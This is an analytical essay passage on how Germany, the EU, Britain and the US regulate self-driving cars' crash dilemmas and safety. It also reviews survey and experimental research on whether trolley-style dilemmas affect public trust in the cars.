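In 2016, Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed a 14-member commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out the commission's 20 rules. The report draws explicitly on trolley cases. It says lawyers already know dilemmas as the "trolley problem" and cites a 1951 article by the German jurist Hans Welzel, published 16 years before Foot's.

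Four of the rules deal with dilemmas:

- Rule 5 tells designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for example through defensive driving, better brakes or limits on where the car may operate.
- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 holds that a choice between one life and another can't be standardised, or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
- Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another.

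The reasoning behind rule 8 comes from criminal law. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court looking back at the circumstances may decide that he isn't culpable. A programmer has to decide in advance, without knowing the circumstances, so the commission thought programmers couldn't readily turn such judgements into code. Other writers had argued that programmers must settle dilemmas because they decide in advance.

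TUM's interview with the commission member Christoph Lütge, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, includes the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Programmers cannot follow this literally, because even a rule to brake in a straight line affects who dies, but they can avoid choosing victims based on who they are.

The commission found it much harder to decide whether cars should take account of the number of people at risk than whether they should take account of personal features. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court had ruled, in a case about hijacked aircraft, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Yet under rule 9, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest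 before anyone knows who they will be. This argument works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose crashes in a city kill 60 pedestrians and 40 car passengers a year. Software that reduced these figures to 48 and 32 would cut both groups' risk by a fifth, so the argument would support it. Software that reduced pedestrian deaths to 30 but raised passenger deaths to 44 would save six more lives, but passengers could object that it made them less safe. People who walk as much as they ride would still gain from it, so whether it meets the condition depends on whether risk is compared for each group of road users or over each person's whole life.

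The commission also considered cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved. Minimising deaths seemed reasonable to the commission in these cases, and saving more lives is the most robust preference in surveys, but the members couldn't reach a consensus and asked for further study.

### From recommendations to law

In 2021 Germany's parliament added driverless cars to the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the country's road traffic act. A car must have a system for avoiding accidents that meets three requirements:

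1. It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm is unavoidable, it takes account of the importance of what is at stake and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal features.

Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. The third requirement therefore doesn't stop a car from swerving into one person to save five, although the constitution might. The act also doesn't define personal features. If a car steered towards a motorcyclist because he was wearing a helmet, as in Goodall's example, a court would have to decide whether a helmet counts as one.

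Another provision could help show how often such cases occur. Owners must store data such as speed, position and acceleration whenever a car crashes, nearly crashes or swerves unexpectedly, and the federal authority can demand the data. These records would identify emergencies that end without a collision, which American crash reports leave out. But the required data don't include camera images, so they wouldn't show who was standing on the path the car didn't take.

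The upper chamber, the Bundesrat, wanted to add a fourth requirement to the same list, on signals and instructions from police officers, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), but the act has only three. The omission may make little practical difference, because the cars must obey traffic law, which already requires drivers to follow police instructions. Still, parliament wrote specific requirements for a rare dilemma and left police instructions, which are much more common, to the general duty to obey traffic law.

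The European Commission's expert group published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020). Its lead author, Jean-François Bonnefon, was one of the Moral Machine's researchers, but its recommendations don't follow the survey's preferences. The group doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It thought the car's behaviour could be acceptable if it resulted from how the car distributes risk all the time, with the aim of making roads safer and protecting different kinds of road user more equally. A dilemma would then need no separate rule, much as in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

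The EU's technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), nevertheless include a rule for trolley cases. They repeat the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics and add that a car may not put the lives of its passengers above those of people outside. This only partly answers the tunnel problem, because the regulation doesn't specify whether the car should hit the wall or the child.

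### What current rules require

Most newer rules focus on how a company shows that its car is safe. Many require a safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards) or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a particular use).

| Rules | Main test before use | Checks during use | Rule on dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
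| Germany | Technical requirements and an approved operating area | Stored data on crashes, near-crashes and swerves | No weighting by personal features |
| European Union | Safety management system and evidence that the risk is reasonable | Reports of safety problems | No weighting by personal features; no priority for passengers |
| United Nations | Safety management system and safety case | Monitoring and reports by the manufacturer | Not among the core requirements |
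| Great Britain | Authorisation against national safety principles | Official investigations of incidents | None in the 2024 Act |
| United States, federal | Equipment standards, which companies certify themselves | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | None since the 2017 guidance |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make British roads safer overall. The government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Germany's ethics commission had wanted an independent agency to do similar work, because it thought lessons from real crashes would be more useful than rules for imagined ones.

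The UN's draft global regulation, which a working party agreed in January 2026, also uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) amended the EU's rules to require manufacturers to arrange safety management with their suppliers and contractors. Testing by a camera supplier, for example, may protect pedestrians more than any rule about whom to hit.

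American federal standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how a car drives. Bode (2026) reports that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained an exemption from these standards and that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab for possible violations. NHTSA can also order recalls.

States decide whether robotaxis may operate, and their rules vary widely. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation and a plan for how emergency workers should deal with the cars. In California, since July 2026, police have been able to send a company a notice of a traffic violation when there is no driver to ticket. Within two minutes of an official emergency message, companies there must also tell their cars to leave or avoid an area. Zipper (2026) reports in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial services and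 that New York City let an eight-car Waymo pilot expire.

NACTO, an association of city transport officials, complains in its guide *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026) that cities often have few tools, if any, to influence how robotaxi companies operate.

### What the ban on personal features achieved

The ban is easy to follow, because a developer can leave age and sex out of the planner, as Geisslinger and colleagues did, and lose little that would help the car avoid crashes. The ban also matches what most people choose when surveys offer equal treatment as an option. It stops a company from programming the Moral Machine's average preferences into its cars, or from selling a car that ranks people by status once sensors can identify them. The ban covers only dilemmas, so a car may still slow down near children.

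The rule has probably had little benefit so far, because no developer is known to have planned such a ranking. Germany's constitutional court had already protected innocent people from being used as a means of saving others, so the country didn't need trolley cases to find the principle. Trolley cases gave the commission a reason to apply that principle to cars and made the danger easy for legislators to understand.

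The ban also misses a more likely form of unequal treatment. If a camera system detects adults more reliably than children, children will be at greater risk even though nobody has given their lives less weight. To find this, a regulator would need to test detection rates for different groups as well as read the planner's code.

### How much risk is acceptable

The philosopher Björn Lundgren thinks regulators have more urgent work than deciding how cars should crash. In *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (2020), he argues that only some crashes involve a real choice, and that good safety requirements could probably save far more people than good choices in those crashes. Regulators also have to decide first whether self-driving cars are safe enough to allow on the road, because if they aren't, how the cars should choose between victims matters little in practice.

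Regulators first have to decide what they mean by safe. Lundgren points out that roundabouts tend to have more crashes than ordinary crossroads but fewer severe ones, so which is safer depends on whether a regulator counts all crashes or only deaths and serious injuries. Regulators also have to decide which human drivers to compare self-driving cars with. Lundgren cites estimates that human error causes about 93% of American crashes and that a third of those errors involve intoxication. Alcohol locks and speed limiters could prevent many of these crashes. If such measures cut human drivers' crashes by a third, a self-driving car that was 20% safer than today's drivers would be less safe than the drivers it replaced.

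A footnote in the EU regulation suggests, as an indication, one death per ten million hours of operation. That is one death per 250 million miles for a car that averages 25 mph, and one per 600 million for a car that averages 60 mph. Over the 3.32 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, the first rate would mean about 13,300 deaths and the second about 5,500. This difference, which comes entirely from measuring risk by the hour instead of by the mile, is about 20 times the earlier guess of 370 lethal dilemmas a year.

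Average safety can also improve while one group of road users faces more risk. Bonnefon and colleagues' first recommendation is that self-driving cars should not cause more physical harm to their users or to other road users than conventional driving does. Applied to each group separately, this would rule out a car that made passengers much safer but cyclists slightly less safe. Britain's aim of safer roads overall would not rule out such a car unless ministers add a similar condition to the safety principles.

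Lundgren's argument is persuasive about priorities, but it doesn't show that the European bans were a mistake, because legislators could add a short clause and still set safety requirements. Dilemmas also don't appear to have crowded out other subjects in Germany. One of the ethics commission's five working groups dealt with unavoidable harm, and most of its 20 rules covered other subjects, such as liability, data and the handover between car and driver. But the commission left its central safety requirement vague. Rule 2 allows self-driving cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, but it doesn't specify how much less, or for whom.

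### When a car may break a traffic rule

A car that must never break a traffic rule can be dangerous or get stuck. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, asked in a consultation whether a self-driving car should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examined the responses in *Ethics of automated vehicles*.

Some respondents wanted no exceptions to speed limits. Others would allow speeding for a few seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. Most would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. About a third would allow it just to keep traffic moving. British law already excuses a driver who mounts the pavement to save a life, but someone has to decide when a car's estimate of the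 danger justifies doing so.

In Germany, a driverless car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop safely and may propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it. This works for a car stuck behind a double-parked van, but a car that blocks an ambulance while waiting for approval could delay the patient's treatment.

Reed and colleagues want governments to set "ethical goal functions", formulas for how cars should weigh different harms and benefits. Citizens would help shape the formulas, and officials would test them in simulation and revise them as evidence came in. Each country could have its own, with cars switching formulas at the border. Reed and colleagues reject letting owners choose a selfish or altruistic setting, because an owner's choice could kill a pedestrian whom another setting would have saved.

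This would make elected officials answerable for values that companies now set in their cost functions. Choosing the numbers is difficult. Reed and colleagues report that everyone who answered a poll at a conference agreed that safety should come before comfort and travel time. But a car that gave safety absolute priority over travel time would hardly ever drive. A useful formula has to state how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and people who agree that safety should come first may disagree about that amount.

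### Police officers, ambulances and school buses

In July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless cars obstructing police and other emergency workers, and later that month it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for such cars. Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that these standards should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving, such as when an officer waves cars through a red light or an ambulance needs a robotaxi to clear a junction. Failures in these situations often don't appear in crash statistics. Waymo, for instance, recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses.

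Tsipursky wants manufacturers to identify these situations in advance and demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops. He also wants remote helpers to have defined powers and companies to log what the helpers do. He proposes a plain-language "safety contract" explaining to the public how robotaxis behave around cyclists, school buses and emergency crews.

His article is an opinion piece and has no figures on how often the failures occur. But regulators can test for these failures much more easily than for dilemmas. An inspector can park a school bus, switch on its red lights and see whether the car stops, then repeat the test in rain or with the bus partly hidden. Nearly everyone agrees that the car should stop, and a car that passes will use the same behaviour on ordinary school days.

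Some exceptional situations do require a trade-off between people. If a robotaxi mounts the pavement to let an ambulance through, it puts pedestrians at slight risk to help a patient. If the rules said only that the car must ignore everyone's age, a regulator would still have to decide how close to the pedestrians it may go.

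## What trolley cases do to public opinion

Journalists often introduce self-driving cars with a crash dilemma, so many readers picture one of these cars killing somebody before they have seen one in ordinary traffic. That might make them less willing to ride in the cars or allow them on their streets. If it does, and the cars are safer than human drivers, trolley cases could lead to more deaths even if no engineer or legislator ever uses them.

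### Does imagining a crash make it seem likelier?

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic in *Availability*. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place.

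The shortcut usually works, because common events tend to be easier to recall. It fails when an event is memorable for some other reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that after seeing an overturned car by the road, many readers will have felt for a while that an accident was more likely. They relied on readers' experience for this claim, but others soon tested the idea in experiments. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter's victory thought it more likely than those who imagined Ford's. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. This changed their predictions about whether the team would play in a major bowl game, but not about its record for the season.

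In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) list several more studies in which imagining an event made it seem more likely. In one, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture.

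Later results support the theory less. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) asked some people to imagine themselves in a specific flood or spell of extreme temperature, and others to think about such events in general terms. The first group didn't see the events as riskier than the second group did. Because both groups had thought about the events, the experiment couldn't detect an effect that both kinds of thinking produce. But Bø and Wolff had earlier found no effect for terrorist attacks either, even compared with people who did neither task.

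Someone who has just finished the Moral Machine has pictured 13 deadly emergencies in a few minutes. If she is like Carroll's students, she will overestimate how often self-driving cars face such choices, and perhaps how often they crash. But she might find the scenes so contrived that she can't picture them happening to her, which could make them seem less likely. She might also trust the cars too much, because the car in a crash dilemma detects everyone correctly and predicts exactly who will die. Experiments on elections and floods can't show which of these happens, so the claim that crash dilemmas make people distrust self-driving cars needs direct evidence.

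### The social dilemma

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) provide the best-known evidence in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which Science published in 2016. They ran six online surveys in 2015 and paid each participant 25 cents. The surveys had 1,928 participants in total, all living in the United States, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of the article.

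| Survey | People | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each type of car, if a relative is riding with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
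| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among ways of programming a car? | A car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | Median likelihood of 21 with the law, 59 without it |

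Participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for a greater number of pedestrians, and were happy for other people to have them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. This is a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted to leave it to others. Governments often solve such problems with a law, as when they require children to be vaccinated before starting school. But participants disliked the idea of a law here and said it would make them much less likely to buy a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore feared that a law could lead to more deaths than it prevented, because people might keep driving themselves for longer.

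As a rough calculation, suppose self-driving cars would halve America's 36,640 road deaths a year, and a perfect rule would save one life in each of the 370 lethal dilemmas a year guessed at earlier. Delaying the cars by one year would lead to about 18,300 more deaths, and the rule would take about 50 years to save that many lives.

The fear is reasonable only if people would do what they said, and the surveys are weak evidence that they would. Participants answered just after imagining a car that would kill them, and sometimes their child as well. If there are 370 lethal dilemmas a year, the same guess as before, one occurs about every nine billion miles, so a car driven 13,000 miles a year would meet one roughly every 690,000 years. The two types of car would be almost equally safe for their owner, yet the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 to 21. Participants may have ignored how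 rare the event was, or they may have objected in principle to owning a car that would sacrifice them. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. Robotaxi passengers also don't buy the car, and they may think no more about its programming than about a taxi driver's ethics.

### Does the Moral Machine create the conflict?

The philosophers Heidi Furey and Scott Hill think the conflict between moral cars and cars that people will buy is an illusion, and they blame the Moral Machine for it. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue in five steps:

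1. The Moral Machine shows people cases that prompt them to save the greater number.
2. In other cases, most people reject that principle. They wouldn't push a large man in front of a trolley, and they think a parent may refuse to divert one from five strangers onto her own four children.
3. What people consider moral is therefore not simply saving the most lives, so it doesn't conflict with what they want to buy.
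4. Because the Moral Machine is so popular and leaves out the other cases, it makes people think they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family.
5. This belief puts people off self-driving cars. It delays a technology that would save far more lives than would be lost through wrong decisions in dilemmas.

The second step is sound, but the third doesn't follow from it. A parent may favour her own children, but a manufacturer has duties to the pedestrian as well as to its customer. The third survey by Bonnefon and colleagues also counts against this step. Even people who imagined a relative in the car gave the sacrifice an average moral rating between 54 and 66 out of 100, though this was lower than the rating from people who imagined riding alone. Their moral view still conflicted with their preference for buying the car that would protect them.

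The dates are a problem for the fourth step. Bonnefon and colleagues finished their surveys in November 2015, seven months before the Moral Machine went online, so the website can't have caused the conflict they found. Furey and Hill could reply that the surveys' own dilemmas had the same effect. They accept that the misunderstanding may be older than the website, and say this would make correcting it more worthwhile. The claim that the website showed only cases about saving the greater number is also exaggerated, since the website varied other features, such as whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

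Some might object that the Moral Machine was only meant to start a conversation. Furey and Hill reply that members of the team used choices from 1.3 million people to build a system for making ethical decisions, and wrote that it could arguably make credible ones. This is a fair answer to the objection that the project had no practical aim. But the last step of their argument is a claim about public opinion, and they have no data on acceptance to support it. They note that attention to the ethics of self-driving cars rose steeply around 2016, but that doesn't show that people became afraid of the cars.

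### The case for arguing in public

Bonnefon and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry. They expected dilemmas, however rare, to influence people's decisions too much because they are such emotional cases. Partly for this reason, they wanted a public discussion of which rules people would accept as citizens and as car owners.

Gill (2021) argues in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* that companies take a risk if they avoid the subject. Sooner or later a car will kill someone in a dilemma. People will then examine how its maker programmed it, and moral outrage will add to the fear that follows any fatal crash. A single such death could do lasting damage to trust in all self-driving cars. Gill also describes a carmaker that said its cars would always put their passengers first, then quickly denied it and suggested that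 it would follow whatever the law allowed. If the public had already debated and accepted a rule, the company could have pointed to it.

This is a good argument for settling the most offensive possibilities early, as Germany did when it banned weighing lives by personal features, but a weaker one for showing people crash dilemmas. The two crashes that most damaged public confidence, in Tempe and San Francisco, involved no choice between victims, so years of public discussion about whom a car should hit would not have prepared people any better for either. People can also discuss how cars should share out risk without picturing a certain death, for example by considering how much room to leave a cyclist.

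### How much do potential passengers care?

Gill found that potential customers disagree with critics who call crash dilemmas a distraction. In his main study, 1,006 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, divided 100 points among ten challenges by how important it was to overcome each before they would adopt a self-driving car.

| Challenge | Average points |
|---|---|
| Whether to harm the passenger or the pedestrian if harm is unavoidable | 13.8 |
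| Bad weather | 12.1 |
| Recognising objects | 11.4 |
| Driving in inner cities | 10.0 |
| Whether to protect the young or the old if harm is unavoidable | 9.8 |
| Who is liable for harm | 9.6 |
| Recognising people's gestures | 9.6 |
| Who pays traffic fines | 8.5 |
| Data privacy | 8.2 |
| Whether to drive through a yellow light | 7.0 |

The choice between passenger and pedestrian ranked first, by a statistically significant margin. It also ranked first when 672 Canadian business students divided the points by how risky each issue seemed. Of the ten challenges, only this one had a score that helped predict how likely the Americans were to buy a self-driving car, and those who gave it more points were less likely to buy one. This doesn't show that the dilemma put them off, because people who already disliked the cars may have chosen it as the most respectable reason for their dislike.

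The lead over bad weather is less than two points, and it depends on how Gill divided up the challenges. The four technical challenges received a total of 43 points, while the two dilemmas about victims received 24. The wording may also have mattered. The descriptions of the dilemmas mention unavoidable harm, but "recognising objects" sounds like a technical detail, even though Elaine Herzberg was killed in Tempe because a car failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Participants might have divided their points differently if that item had read "whether the car will notice you crossing the road".

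Gill attributes the result to probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people react to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Availability, by contrast, makes people think an event is likelier than it is. Telling people how rare dilemmas are should therefore reassure them if they have overestimated the number, but not if they already know it and don't care. Gill had told his participants that some of the challenges were less likely to occur than others, and they still put the dilemma first.

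It is unclear whether people had this concern before the debate or because of it. Gill found that earlier participation in studies of such dilemmas made no difference to the result, which might suggest that the concern was already there. But everyone in his surveys had just thought about the dilemma, because they had to read about it, along with the other challenges, and answer questions about it correctly before going on. His measure of earlier exposure also covered only research studies, in which just 14.5% of the Americans had taken part, so it would have missed people who had read about trolley cases in newspapers. A better test would be to ask people what worries them about self-driving cars before giving them a list, then count how many mention a choice between victims.

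Gill did confirm one part of the social dilemma. He asked the same participants whether a car should protect passengers, protect pedestrians or give priority to neither. More of them chose to protect passengers when the question was about a car for their own use than when it was about self-driving cars in general. Because they could choose neither, the forced choice can't explain the whole gap that Bonnefon and colleagues found. Gill tried to close the gap by telling people what others had chosen, making "no priority" the default, and telling them that others would see their choice, but none of these worked. The quarter of participants who were keenest to buy a self-driving car showed no such gap, because they favoured passengers in everyone's car.

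### How the description changes willingness

A few sentences about safety can change how willing people say they are to use a self-driving car. After presenting eight dilemmas, Tolmeijer and colleagues showed all 406 participants six short descriptions of self-driving cars and asked how likely they would be to use each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness was 0.56 after the first two descriptions, which were neutral accounts of what the car could do. It fell to 0.43 after the next two, which gave information about crashes, and rose to 0.69 after the last two, which described benefits and compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers.

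On the five-point scale that participants used, these averages are about 3.2, 2.7 and 3.7, so willingness moved from slightly favourable to slightly unfavourable and then to clearly favourable. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that people's stated acceptance isn't stable, and that researchers and journalists should describe the cars' abilities realistically. The result also suggests that crash figures reduce acceptance less when readers can compare them with human drivers' record.

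Everyone saw the descriptions in the same order, which makes the size of each effect uncertain. The comparison may have reassured people more because it came straight after the crashes. The descriptions within each pair also differed. Average willingness was 0.49 after the first neutral description and 0.62 after the second, a gap as large as the one between the neutral pair and the crash pair. Some of the changes may therefore have come from details of the descriptions rather than whether they were positive or negative. And because every participant had already answered the dilemmas, nobody can tell from this survey whether the dilemmas changed willingness.

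### The experiment that is needed

A brief search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to answer crash dilemmas or not, and then measured their trust in self-driving cars. Two studies come close. In *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching*, 200 people watched videos based on the trolley problem and rated their trust in the car. People who favoured saving the greater number trusted it more than people who put moral rules first. But this compares people with different moral views, and doesn't show whether the videos changed anyone's trust.

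*Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* (Hurst and Sintov, 2022) distinguishes trust in a car's competence from trust in its integrity, which is roughly trust that it will do the right thing. The study randomly varied messages about both in an experiment with 938 Americans. Messages that raised the car's perceived integrity made people more willing to use self-driving cars and to support policies that favour them. A crash dilemma could plausibly raise or lower trust in the car's integrity. It might reassure people that somebody has thought about right and wrong, or alarm them with the idea of a machine that chooses victims.

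To find out, researchers could randomly divide people into four groups. The first would answer crash dilemmas. The second would answer the same dilemmas and then learn how rare they are thought to be. The third would spend the same amount of time on everyday driving choices, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, and the fourth would do a task unrelated to cars. Everyone would then estimate how often self-driving cars have to choose between victims, rate the cars' competence and integrity, and say whether they would ride in one. In a city with robotaxis, the researchers could also offer a free ride and record who took it. They should repeat the questions some weeks later, since any effect of a vivid scene may fade.

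The experiment would not be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, which is a small effect, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390 people

That makes about 1,570 people in all, fewer than Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed in 2015. If the first group trusted the cars less than the fourth, Furey and Hill would have the evidence they lack. If the second group trusted them as much as the fourth, the harm would come mainly from people overestimating how common dilemmas are, and journalists could prevent it with one sentence saying that they are rare. If the second group knew that dilemmas were rare and still distrusted the cars, that sentence wouldn't be enough.

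### Distrust without dilemmas

People have many other reasons to distrust self-driving cars. In a 2018 Gallup poll cited by Hurst and Sintov, 47% of Americans thought roads would be safest if people drove all or most of the vehicles. Gill cites a 2019 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which nearly three-quarters of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Both polls are too old to show what people think now that robotaxis carry passengers in several cities, and neither shows how much of the fear has to do with dilemmas. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* describes a survey in which 41% of people said they wouldn't consider a self-driving car because they didn't trust the technology, but that distrust could be about anything from faulty sensors to how the car would choose whom to harm.

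People also judge machines more harshly than human drivers for the same crash. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes six crashes that were identical except for who or what was driving. In five of them, people blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver and trusted it less. Gill cites research by Shariff and colleagues in which people would consider adopting self-driving cars only once the cars were substantially safer than human drivers. This demand can be rational, even though cars that are only slightly safer would still save lives. A driver who is always sober and careful may already be much safer than average, and would then be at greater risk in a car that is only slightly safer than average.

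If the demand for much safer cars is the main obstacle, solving crash dilemmas will do little to remove it. A record like Waymo's, with 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, addresses that demand directly, if people hear about it from someone they trust. The effect of Tolmeijer and colleagues' comparison with human drivers is consistent with this.

Riding in a self-driving car may change opinions more than reading about one. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite research in which people had a higher opinion of the cars after some experience with them. Polls that compare riders with everyone else can't measure this effect, because the riders may already have trusted the cars before they got in. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving free rides to a random half of a study's volunteers and asking both halves the same questions afterwards. The result would still apply only to people willing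 to volunteer, which leaves out those who are too frightened to get in.
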